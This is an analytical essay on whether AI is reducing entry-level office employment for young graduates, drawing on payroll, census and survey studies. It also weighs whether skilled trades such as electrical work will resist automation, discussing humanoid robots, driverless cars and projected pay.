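Junior office jobs often involve routine research, analysis and writing, much of which AI can now do, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). Employers give such work to beginners because it is easy to explain and check, which also makes it easy to hand to an AI agent.

Young people would also suffer first from any cut in hiring. Suppose a firm employs 400 people, ten of each age from 22 to 61, and hires ten 22-year-olds a year to replace the ten who retire. If it halves its hiring for three years without dismissing anyone, its workforce shrinks by less than 4 per cent, to 385. But the number of staff aged 22 to 25 falls by 38 per cent, from 40 to 25.

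The result would be the same if the firm had cut hiring because of high interest rates. Falling employment among young people is therefore weak evidence about AI unless the fall is larger in occupations exposed to AI than in others.

### A gap of 19 per cent

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for that difference in records from ADP, which runs the payrolls of firms with more than 26 million American workers. Their August 2026 revision follows a fixed set of firms up to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by how much language models could speed up or perform each occupation's tasks.

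Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two occupation groups most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Older workers in exposed occupations did much better, and employment of those aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 per cent.

The study's main finding is that young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with other occupations. The table illustrates this with invented starting numbers.

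| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 1,000 | 890 | −11% |
| Less exposed occupations | 1,000 | 1,100 | +10% |

To keep pace with the others, exposed occupations would have needed 1,100 young workers. They have 890, which is 19 per cent fewer, but the number actually fell by only 110, from 1,000. The relative decline would also be 19 per cent if the number of young workers had grown by 5 per cent in exposed occupations and by 30 per cent in the others.

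When a young person takes a job in a less exposed occupation instead of an exposed one, that choice counts twice in a comparison of the two groups, as a loss to one and a gain to the other. Suppose each group would have had 1,000 young workers, but 100 future bookkeepers become nursing aides instead. Exposed occupations then have 900 young workers and the others have 1,100, a relative decline of 18 per cent, though everyone has a job. In the ADP records, growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss in exposed ones, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9 per cent. *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly update by Richardson, put that total 1.3 per cent lower in July 2026 than a year earlier.

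Amodei thinks AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs by May 2030. Even a 19 per cent loss would be far less than that, though more than three years remain until then.

The gap comes from hiring. Young people became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, at least as much so in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay followed much the same trend in both. (Brynjolfsson and colleagues do cite a Californian study with tentative evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates.)

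The study also used Anthropic's usage records to compare occupations by how much people use Claude for automation and for augmentation. For each standard deviation of extra automation, employment growth was about ten percentage points lower among 22- to 25-year-olds and about four points lower among those aged 26 to 30. Among older workers the difference was small or absent. Augmentation was not associated with such losses, and workers over 40 did slightly better in occupations where it was common. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because high interest rates would not obviously hurt young people most in the jobs that chatbot users automate.

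One possible reason for the age difference is that AI is better at replacing knowledge people can learn from books than knowledge they pick up on the job. A new payroll clerk may know the tax rules, but an experienced one also knows which managers forget to report overtime. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on book learning, but that result was no longer statistically significant once the economists accounted for how many workers had degrees.

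### Why 16 per cent became 19

In November 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported a relative decline of 16 per cent. The new figure of 19 per cent is a different measure, a simple comparison of growth rates. By that measure, the shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025, so it has widened by four percentage points in less than a year.

The 16 per cent figure comes from comparing workers within the same firm. If a bank has a bad year and hires fewer people of every kind, it will have fewer young analysts and fewer young security guards, so the comparison cancels out the bank's troubles and leaves only a shift from one kind of worker to the other. This matters because young people in exposed jobs might work for the firms that suffered most when borrowing became expensive.

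This part of the evidence has become weaker. In the study's first version, from August 2025, the within-firm decline for the most exposed fifth of occupations was about 11 per cent. The same method now gives about 5 per cent, which could easily be chance. For the next most exposed fifth, however, the estimate is about 12 per cent, slightly more than before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had improved how they matched job titles to occupations and filled in many of the titles missing from about 30 per cent of records, and the within-firm results were sensitive to these changes. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they accept that this raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused.

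ADP's clients aren't typical of the whole economy, because they include few very small firms and many jobs exposed to AI. In a large official survey, young people's employment grew only about two percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024, and the true difference could be zero. In ADP's payroll records, the gap over a similar period is 13 points. But in professional services, information and finance, the gap is 21 points in the official survey and 23 in ADP's records. The two sources differ mostly on schools, hospitals and government. The payroll study is therefore fairly reliable for the industries where desk jobs are concentrated, but doubtful for young workers in general.

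### Lower earnings after exposed degrees

If a computer science graduate can't find a programming job and works in a restaurant, a study of occupations no longer counts them as a young programmer, so it can't show how much they lost. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, follows graduates into whatever industry they work in. Its economists linked records of people's degree subjects to records of their employment and earnings.

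The economists measured each subject's exposure to AI by the jobs its graduates had usually entered, then divided subjects into ten groups. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) lists computer science, accounting, journalism and engineering among the most exposed, and nursing and education among the least.

After ChatGPT appeared, graduates in the most exposed group became five percentage points less likely to have a job in the quarter after graduation, and their initial earnings fell by 13 per cent. About half of the fall in earnings came from lower pay within the industries that hired them, and the rest from a shift towards lower-paying industries such as restaurants and retail. According to the working paper, the fall in earnings was comparable to the effect of graduating into a large recession, although there was no recession.

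The losses shrink in the years after graduation, and recent classes change jobs more often, so some graduates probably take a poor job and then find a better one. But the most exposed graduates had not fully caught up by the end of the period studied.

The timing of the losses makes it hard to blame AI for all of them. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, points out that the most exposed group's earnings were already weakening before ChatGPT. The decline then deepened almost immediately after its release, when very few firms were using AI. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, another Census Bureau paper, found that hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries also fell immediately after the release, and that employment of that age group fell by 12 per cent over ten quarters.

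Some employers may have hired less because they expected AI to do the work soon. But a sudden drop in early 2023 fits the end of the pandemic hiring boom at least as well. The widening of the payroll gap in 2025 and 2026 is easier to connect with AI, because many more firms were using it by then.

### No jump in graduate unemployment

The summer of 2026 should have been a good time to check whether AI was shutting out new graduates. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) argue that 2026 was perhaps the first year when enough workplaces used AI for its effects on graduates to be detectable. They used the government's monthly household survey to follow people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education.

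Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, because so many people finish college at once. Fairlie and Wu therefore compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. Unemployment didn't spike, and it didn't rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees.

The official unemployment rate counts only people who have recently looked for work, so it leaves out graduates who have given up or haven't started looking. Fairlie and Wu added everyone who wanted a job but wasn't searching, a group they call the "sidelined unemployed". The resulting rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it still showed no significant increase in 2026.

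### How the three results fit together

Suppose an accounting graduate can't get an accounting job. What each study would record depends on what the graduate does next.

| The graduate | Young people in exposed jobs | Graduate earnings | Graduate unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in a shop | Fewer | Lower | No change |
| Keeps applying for accounting jobs | Fewer | None yet | Higher |
| Wants a job but isn't searching | Fewer | None yet | Higher only if the count includes the sidelined |
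| Starts a master's degree | Fewer | Lower or none | Not counted |

Only two of these four choices would affect Fairlie and Wu's figures. The Census Bureau's finding about restaurants and retail suggests that graduates who miss out commonly take shop work or similar jobs, since few people with rent to pay can stay unemployed for long.

The damage is also concentrated. If one graduate in ten took a degree in the most exposed group, and that exposure raised their unemployment rate by five percentage points, the rate among all graduates would rise by only half a point, which a household survey could easily miss. Smaller losses in other exposed subjects would add to the rise but would also be hard to detect.

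Fairlie and Wu's baseline for 2026 was the four previous years, and ChatGPT was already available in three of those summers. A gradual deterioration would produce a smaller jump in 2026 than a sudden one. Unemployment among new graduates had already risen before that summer, reaching 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to SIEPR.

The comparison with young people without degrees may hide part of the effect. A graduate who takes a job in a shop may be taking it from somebody who never went to college. AI could then raise unemployment in both groups while hardly changing the difference between them. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, instead concludes that AI probably isn't the cause, because unemployment has risen among young people with and without degrees. That is reasonable for the youth labour market as a whole, but it doesn't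 explain why accounting graduates have lost ground to nursing graduates.

A large flow of graduates into shops and restaurants should also raise the share in jobs that don't need a degree. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put this share at 42 per cent of recent graduates in the second quarter of 2026 (Gioino, 2026, *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up*). However, EPI notes that the share has risen only slightly in three years and was higher as late as 2017. The three studies are therefore compatible only if the harm is serious for a minority of graduates and small for the rest.

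### Interest rates, remote work and over-hiring

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 17.9 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations for this gap by comparing occupations that were alike in some respect other than AI exposure. The table shows how much of the gap remained after each adjustment.

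| What the comparison accounts for | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Accounting for interest rates made almost no difference. The occupations most sensitive to them tend to be in industries such as construction, where exposure to AI is low. But the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make things, so it may miss how expensive borrowing affects software companies. Tucker, using a different method, attributes up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment by mid-2025 to interest rates.

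Remote work could reduce junior hiring because it is hard to train someone colleagues rarely meet, but the evidence conflicts. Using online professional profiles and job adverts, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with payroll records, the effect of AI grew and the effect of remote work mostly disappeared. Neither dataset is obviously better. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work.

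Over-hiring was worst in technology, but leaving out technology firms or computing occupations hardly changes the payroll results. The pandemic boom accounts for part of the fall. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since dropped by about 30. The first 13 points of that drop reversed the boom, which was over by late 2022. The other 17 came afterwards, whereas a correction for over-hiring would normally stop at the old level.

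Education is the most troublesome factor. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and in another sample of firms it leaves only about a third, which could be due to chance. After all three adjustments, the remaining 8 points could also be due to chance. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, employers might have become warier of them for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also hurt graduates more, since colleges mostly teach the kind of knowledge that language models have absorbed. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. The gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have a degree, so a problem with graduates can't explain all of it.

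EPI has a simpler explanation. Employers are hiring fewer people of every kind, and EPI calls this a major cause of young graduates' difficulties. As the firm with 400 staff shows, a general hiring slump would hurt beginners most. It could also hurt those in exposed occupations more than others, because jobs that require a degree hire more of their beginners at 22 or later, so the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in those jobs depends heavily on new hires. But a general slump can't easily explain the gap in jobs that don't require a degree, or the link with automation.

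### Where experienced workers come from

The ILO expects AI to transform most exposed jobs. In August 2026 it also warned that AI makes it harder for young people to land a first job, according to Swissinfo's *AI inhibits job prospects of young people, says Geneva-based ILO* (2026). These positions are consistent because when AI takes over an accountant's routine tasks, the accountant's job changes, but the trainee who would have done those tasks may never be hired.

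A poor start at work can have lasting effects. The Russell Sage Foundation's *The Changing College-to-Work Transition and The Rise of Precarious Graduates* cites research showing that early difficulties can reduce people's earnings and slow their progress to better jobs. Gioino cites an analysis in which 52 per cent of graduates were in jobs that didn't require a degree within a year of leaving college, and 45 per cent were still in them a decade later. That analysis can't separate the harm done by a poor first job from the weaker prospects some graduates had anyway.

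Employers may also lose money, because trainees' routine work has helped to pay for their training. Suppose a trainee accountant costs a firm $60,000 a year and does $45,000 worth of work, mostly routine. Two years of training then cost the firm $30,000. If AI does the routine work for almost nothing and the trainee's remaining work is worth $15,000 a year, the same training costs $90,000. The firm gets that money back only if the accountant stays, and a rival that trains nobody can afford to offer a higher salary.

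Each firm can therefore save money by leaving the training to others, until too few experienced accountants are left to hire. The shortage would develop slowly. If the firm with 400 staff kept its hiring at half the old level for ten years, it would have 50 people aged 22 to 31 instead of 100, but just as many older staff as before. By the time it noticed a lack of people in their thirties who could check accounts prepared by an AI, it would need years to train them.

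How much this harms firms depends on how right Musk is. If AI can do experienced accountants' work by 2036, firms won't need the people they didn't train, though those people will still have lost their careers. If AI still needs expert supervision, firms will have stopped training the experts they need. Rising pay for experienced staff would give firms a reason to train people again, but someone who graduated in 2026 would then be competing with new graduates ten years younger.

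AI could also make beginners useful sooner. Fairlie and Wu note that it may reduce the expertise a person needs to enter an occupation. A trainee who can ask an AI to explain an unfamiliar tax rule needs less of a senior colleague's time, so training costs less. But the trainee has to get the job first, and payroll records so far show employers hiring fewer young people in occupations where AI does most of the work it is given.

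## Will skilled trades last longer?

Young people who can't find a first office job are often told to learn a trade instead. That advice depends on Musk's claim that AI will replace desk jobs well before physical ones. The claim looks sound for repair work in existing buildings, because robot hands are still unreliable. It is much weaker for physical work in general, since power looms took over weaving two centuries ago and driverless cars already carry passengers on a large scale. Even a trade that no robot can do might pay less if enough former office workers enter it.

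### Why physical work is harder to automate

The roboticist Hans Moravec described the basic difficulty in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Computers could play draughts and do the kind of reasoning that intelligence tests measure, but they could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to refine animals' senses and movement but very little time to refine abstract reasoning. Picking up a screw feels easy only because people are unaware of most of what their brains are doing.

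A more recent problem is the lack of training data for robots. Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. Nobody has kept a comparable record of how hard a plumber's fingers press on a fitting or how a thread feels just before it strips, and video shows the movement without recording the force.

Tesla's cars record what happens on the road wherever their owners drive, but the company has no such fleet of robots. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of its Optimus humanoids and have them practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy". An apprentice electrician gets about 2,000 hours of paid practice a year for four or five years. If 20,000 robots practised for 20 hours a day, they would accumulate 400,000 hours daily, as much as at least 40 apprenticeships,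 so the shortage of data may not last. Varied data will probably be harder to collect, because a thousand hours in one practice kitchen would not show a robot how other kitchens differ.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' guide *Electricians* explains that wiring a new building is often simpler than maintaining an old one because the wires are easier to reach. Robots will probably be able to wire new houses long before they can repair old ones, where the fault may be behind a fitted cupboard or in a cramped loft. Safety rules also slow automation. Most US states require electricians to pass a test and hold a licence. They wrote these rules for people, so for some time a licensed electrician would probably have to take responsibility for a robot's work.

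Even a robot with perfect AI could be a bad purchase if its fingers kept breaking. Musk told investors in October 2026 that Tesla still had to make sure Optimus doesn't wear out after a month of use. A $30,000 robot working 20 hours a day would cost $50 per hour of work if it lasted 30 days, but $1.37 if it lasted three years. The median American electrician earns $30.38 an hour. The robot figures exclude electricity, repairs and supervision.

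### One visit by an electrician

Suppose half the sockets in a kitchen have stopped working and the owner calls an electrician. The minutes in this table are invented.

| Step | Minutes | What AI can do now | Needs hands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the call and booking the visit | 10 | All of it | No |
| Driving to the house | 25 | A driverless car could do it in some cities | No |
| Working out likely causes | 15 | Most of it, from photos and the owner's answers | No |
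| Reaching the wiring and testing it | 30 | Interpret the readings | Yes |
| Pricing the repair | 10 | Draft the quote | No |
| Replacing a damaged cable and socket | 50 | Look up the electrical code | Yes |
| Checking that the circuit is safe | 10 | Record the results | Yes |
| Writing the certificate and invoice | 15 | Nearly all of it | No |
| Total | 165 | | 90 minutes |

Fifty of the 165 minutes are desk work, and small firms already use AI for some of it. Eugene Kuznietsov left digital marketing in Toronto and co-founded a company that repairs glass doors and windows. According to SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026), he uses Claude Code to run much of the company's administration.

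If AI cut the 50 minutes to ten, the visit would take 125 minutes and the electrician could fit 32 per cent more visits into the same hours. This is the help Musk predicted for people who work with their hands, but some may not welcome it. Unless customers order 32 per cent more repairs, a town will need fewer electricians, even if robots do none of the repairs.

AI that helps with diagnosis could also lower pay in the trades, as computers did for stock clerks by taking over their harder tasks. If a helper can use a phone to find out which wire to test and what the reading means, a firm may send the helper instead of someone with 20 years' experience. Licensing limits this, though one licensed electrician might supervise several helpers.

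### Optimus and other robots

Tesla has not yet delivered an Optimus robot to an outside customer. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company was building several hundred a week in September 2026. But the robots' hands broke, suppliers couldn't keep up, and the AI couldn't apply what it had learned to new situations.

In October Tesla announced that it had started production on a line in Fremont, California, designed to build a million robots a year. Musk said it would take at least a year to reach that rate. 易 (2026) notes in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that Tesla's quarterly report gave no figures for robots built, orders or revenue. The design capacity is therefore a poor guide to what the line produces.

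Musk expects to deliver the first robots to other companies around the end of 2027, for industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock. At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December, he again gave the fourth quarter of 2027 as the target for a useful robot made at scale, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). In January he had said robots would be able to do surgeons' work within three years. In October a Tesla engineer still described the hand as among the hardest parts to design, because its fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and tough enough for constant wear.

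The supply of parts could also hold Tesla back. A million robots would need 14 million harmonic reducers, the precision gears in their joints, or about six times current annual world production, according to QbitAI's *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台* (2026). This is one of the best arguments for Musk's view that desk jobs will go before skilled trades, because a developer can send a program to every office on the same day, but somebody has to build each robot. Even if AI could do plumbing tomorrow, most plumbers would probably have several years' warning.

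Other companies have published results from real work. The American company Figure tested its humanoid robots at a BMW factory in South Carolina. *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* (2025) reports that over 11 months the robots placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours of running time, or about one part every 50 seconds. The work was useful but limited to one task at one station, and Figure found that the forearm was the component most likely to fail.

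Ordinary industrial robots have done such repetitive work for decades. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million of them in 2024. They work well because engineers arrange the factory around them, so each part arrives in the same place at the same angle. Building sites rarely allow this, and robots there tend to do one step each. For example, Hilti's Jaibot follows a digital plan to drill holes in ceilings, and then people hang the pipes.

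Homes are even less orderly. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, AI systems controlled robots through 50 household tasks in simulated homes. The winning entry scored 26 per cent, with partial credit for unfinished tasks, according to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025). The contest and the BMW trial are both about a year old, and robots have probably improved since. But Musk listed much the same problems in October.

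### Driving is physical too

"Moving atoms" is too broad a category because it includes driving, which is already being automated. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gives more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). If a full-time taxi driver gives two rides an hour, that is the work of more than 6,000 drivers. In Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

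Driving moves a lot of matter, but a self-driving car doesn't need hands. It only has to steer, accelerate and brake, mainly to avoid touching anything, while an electrician's job consists largely of handling things. Roads also have standard markings and signs, every trip produces more data, and on a city street a car can usually stop if its software can't handle a situation.

Stopping is more dangerous on a freeway, where Waymo has had the most trouble. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to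 Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

If a few driverless cars ignore a road closure, the authorities can suspend the whole fleet because every car runs the same software, whereas a taxi driver who did the same might have only their own licence suspended. Customers who relied entirely on robot plumbers could also lose them all at once, which is a reason to keep some human plumbers even after robots become good. The cars kept working in the cities during the suspension, though, so it doesn't show that driving is safe from automation.

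A lorry driver therefore has more reason to worry than a plumber, and perhaps more than some office workers. Musk's claim that desk jobs will go before physical ones is most plausible if "physical" means skilled manual work in places that keep changing.

### Demand for electricians

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 821,000 electricians' jobs in the United States in 2025 and projects 896,900 in 2035, a rise of 9 per cent. In *Employment Projections* (2026), it projected a rise of only 3.5 per cent for all jobs. Electricians' median pay was $63,190 in May 2025, compared with $50,980 for all workers.

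These projections don't support the order Musk predicts, however. The bureau expects the number of software developers to grow by 10 per cent over the same decade, slightly faster than the number of electricians. Developers' median pay is $135,980, so a typical developer who became a typical electrician would lose more than half their salary, even after finishing the training.

Ten-year projections are a weak guide to sudden change in either occupation. Zack Fritz, an economist at the trade association Associated Builders and Contractors, said "little weight should be put on" the growth figures in an earlier round of projections, the construction magazine ENR reported. Construction jobs had grown by 22 per cent in the decade before that round, and the bureau projected growth of 5.6 per cent for the next decade.

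The bureau also expects about 72,700 openings for electricians a year. Only about one in ten would be a new job. The rest would replace people who leave, which the bureau's figures imply will be some 65,000 a year. If electricians' ages were spread evenly over a 40-year career, about 21,000 would retire each year. Unless the workforce is far older than that, most of the openings must come from people who change occupation, become supervisors or stop working early, rather than from the ageing workforce often given as the reason.

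Physical strain may force people in some trades to stop working early, even if the trade itself lasts. *In the age of AI, should we tell our kids to become* (Alter, 2026) cites a study of American bricklayers and other masonry workers. Each year, 105 in every 10,000 had an over-exertion injury that kept them off work, compared with 69 in construction as a whole.

Data centres are the main reason for the current excitement about skilled trades. AI companies need electricians to wire these buildings, and power companies need them to upgrade the grid. *This talent CEO says laid-off tech workers are ignoring a $300K* (Angelo, 2026) puts the data-centre build-out at $700 billion and reports a recruitment executive's promise of $300,000 in pay. But nine in ten electricians earned less than $108,510 in 2025, though the official figure excludes overtime and the self-employed. Fortune (2026) reports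 that a 22-year-old about to qualify as an electrician expected to earn around $71,000.

Some current evidence favours the trades. Alter quotes Annie Lowrey, who wrote in The Atlantic that demand for pipe fitters and crane operators in their twenties had "soared", and that, for the first time in recent history, people who left education after high school were spending less time unemployed than college graduates. This fits Musk's prediction that desk jobs will go first, but it could have other causes. Immigration to the United States has fallen sharply, and construction employs many immigrants, so contractors may be short of workers regardless of AI.

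Skilled trades will also provide only a small part of the new physical work. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reports that the bureau projects 847,300 new jobs for home health and personal care aides by 2035, more than 11 times as many as for electricians. Care work is at least as hard to automate as wiring, but it pays much less because many people can do it.

### What an inflow of trainees could do to pay

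The three office industries whose employment fell or stalled after the Rogan interview have about 34.4 million jobs, roughly 42 times the number of electricians. If one in 400 of those workers became an electrician, the number of electricians would rise by 86,000, or 10.5 per cent.

The effect on pay depends on how many more electricians employers would hire at a lower wage. If a one per cent fall in pay leads them to employ one per cent more, pay must fall by about 9.5 per cent before all the newcomers have jobs, which takes the median from $63,190 to about $57,200. If employers respond only half as strongly, pay falls by 18 per cent to about $51,800, barely more than the median for all workers. The 821,000 existing electricians would take the same cut.

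This assumes that everybody arrives at once. If the same 86,000 people arrived over ten years, they would fill 8,600 of the 72,700 openings each year, and pay might hardly change if fewer school leavers applied. How quickly office work changes therefore matters to electricians too. Training slows the inflow, since an apprenticeship takes four or five years and an employer has to offer a place. The first sign of a rush would probably be a long queue for apprenticeships, in which a 45-year-old accountant might lose out to an 18-year-old. Wangers (2026) objects in *We Can’t Weld Our Way Out of This* that people who tell laid-off professionals to learn a trade ignore the expense and emotional strain of starting again.

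Electricians' customers could also have less money. If office workers' households account for 40 per cent of a firm's sales and spend a quarter less on repairs, the firm loses a tenth of its sales. Some of those households might do small repairs themselves, with an AI explaining each step.

Construction booms end, too. American construction employment fell by about 30 per cent between 2006 and early 2011, after the housing boom collapsed. Someone who starts an apprenticeship at the end of 2026 will qualify in 2030 or 2031, when companies may have finished most of their data centres or stopped paying for them. Electricians need not fear all these risks at once. If AI disappoints investors, data-centre construction could collapse, but office workers would keep their jobs and continue paying for repairs. If AI succeeds as Musk expects, construction may continue, but with more people competing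 for the work.

### Who is changing course

Students have started to avoid computing. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, although total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, according to National Student Clearinghouse data reported in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Enrolment in these programmes fell by 18 per cent over two years, so it must have fallen by about 7 per cent in the first year and faster in the second.

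This is good evidence that fewer students want to study computing, but it doesn't show why, or where they went instead. News reports about laid-off programmers would put people off even if high interest rates, rather than AI, had caused the layoffs. Someone who chooses finance over computer science has only moved from one exposed subject to another. Graduate programmes lost 27 per cent of their students over the two years, but many graduate students come from abroad, so visa rules may explain part of the drop.

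Interest in trade schools has grown. Prada (2026), in *Gen Z Is Choosing Trade School as AI Threatens White-Collar Jobs*, reports rising enrolment but says that young people want good pay without large student debts, which would be a sensible motive even without AI. AFP's *'Job forever'* (2026) describes a shift in attitudes since before the pandemic, when young people heard mainly about four-year degrees. Enrolment figures count people who start a course, some of whom will drop out or fail to find an apprenticeship.

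The Conversation's *Time to retrain?* (2026) reports that British hiring of generation Z workers in construction and trades rose by 16.8 per cent in the year to January 2026. Generation Z means people born in or after 1997, so each year another group of 16-year-olds joins its workforce and nobody ages out. If employers hired equally from every age, going from 12 year groups to 13 would raise the number hired by about 8 per cent. Roughly half of the increase might therefore have happened without any change in young people's preferences.

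SmarterArticles summarises a Guardian article of 6 November 2026 about three American white-collar workers who had left their careers because of AI. Vanessa Hsia left public relations to study for a master's degree in comparative literature. Kara, a former advertising producer, is concentrating on acting and works in a café. A software engineer who asked to be called Chris joined the police. None took up a skilled trade, and only two now do physical work.

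Their reasons were also mixed. Hsia was burnt out, and Chris said AI had taken much of the fun out of coding. These cases show that some people will give up an office career before being laid off, but not how many. The Guardian did not present them as evidence of an exodus.

The job site FlexJobs surveyed over 3,000 white-collar professionals in North America in late 2025, and more than 60 per cent said they would consider a skilled trade for greater stability. But many of them may never enter one, and people who use a job site may be unusually keen to change jobs. In *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs*, Yoder (2026) found young people leaving office work for teaching and health care as well as the trades, and accepting trade-offs to do it.

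If enough people act on the forecast, they could make it less accurate. Most students who turned away from computer science in 2026 would have graduated around 2030, about when this year's apprentices qualify. If companies still need programmers then, the students who stayed will face less competition for those jobs, while new electricians will face more for theirs.
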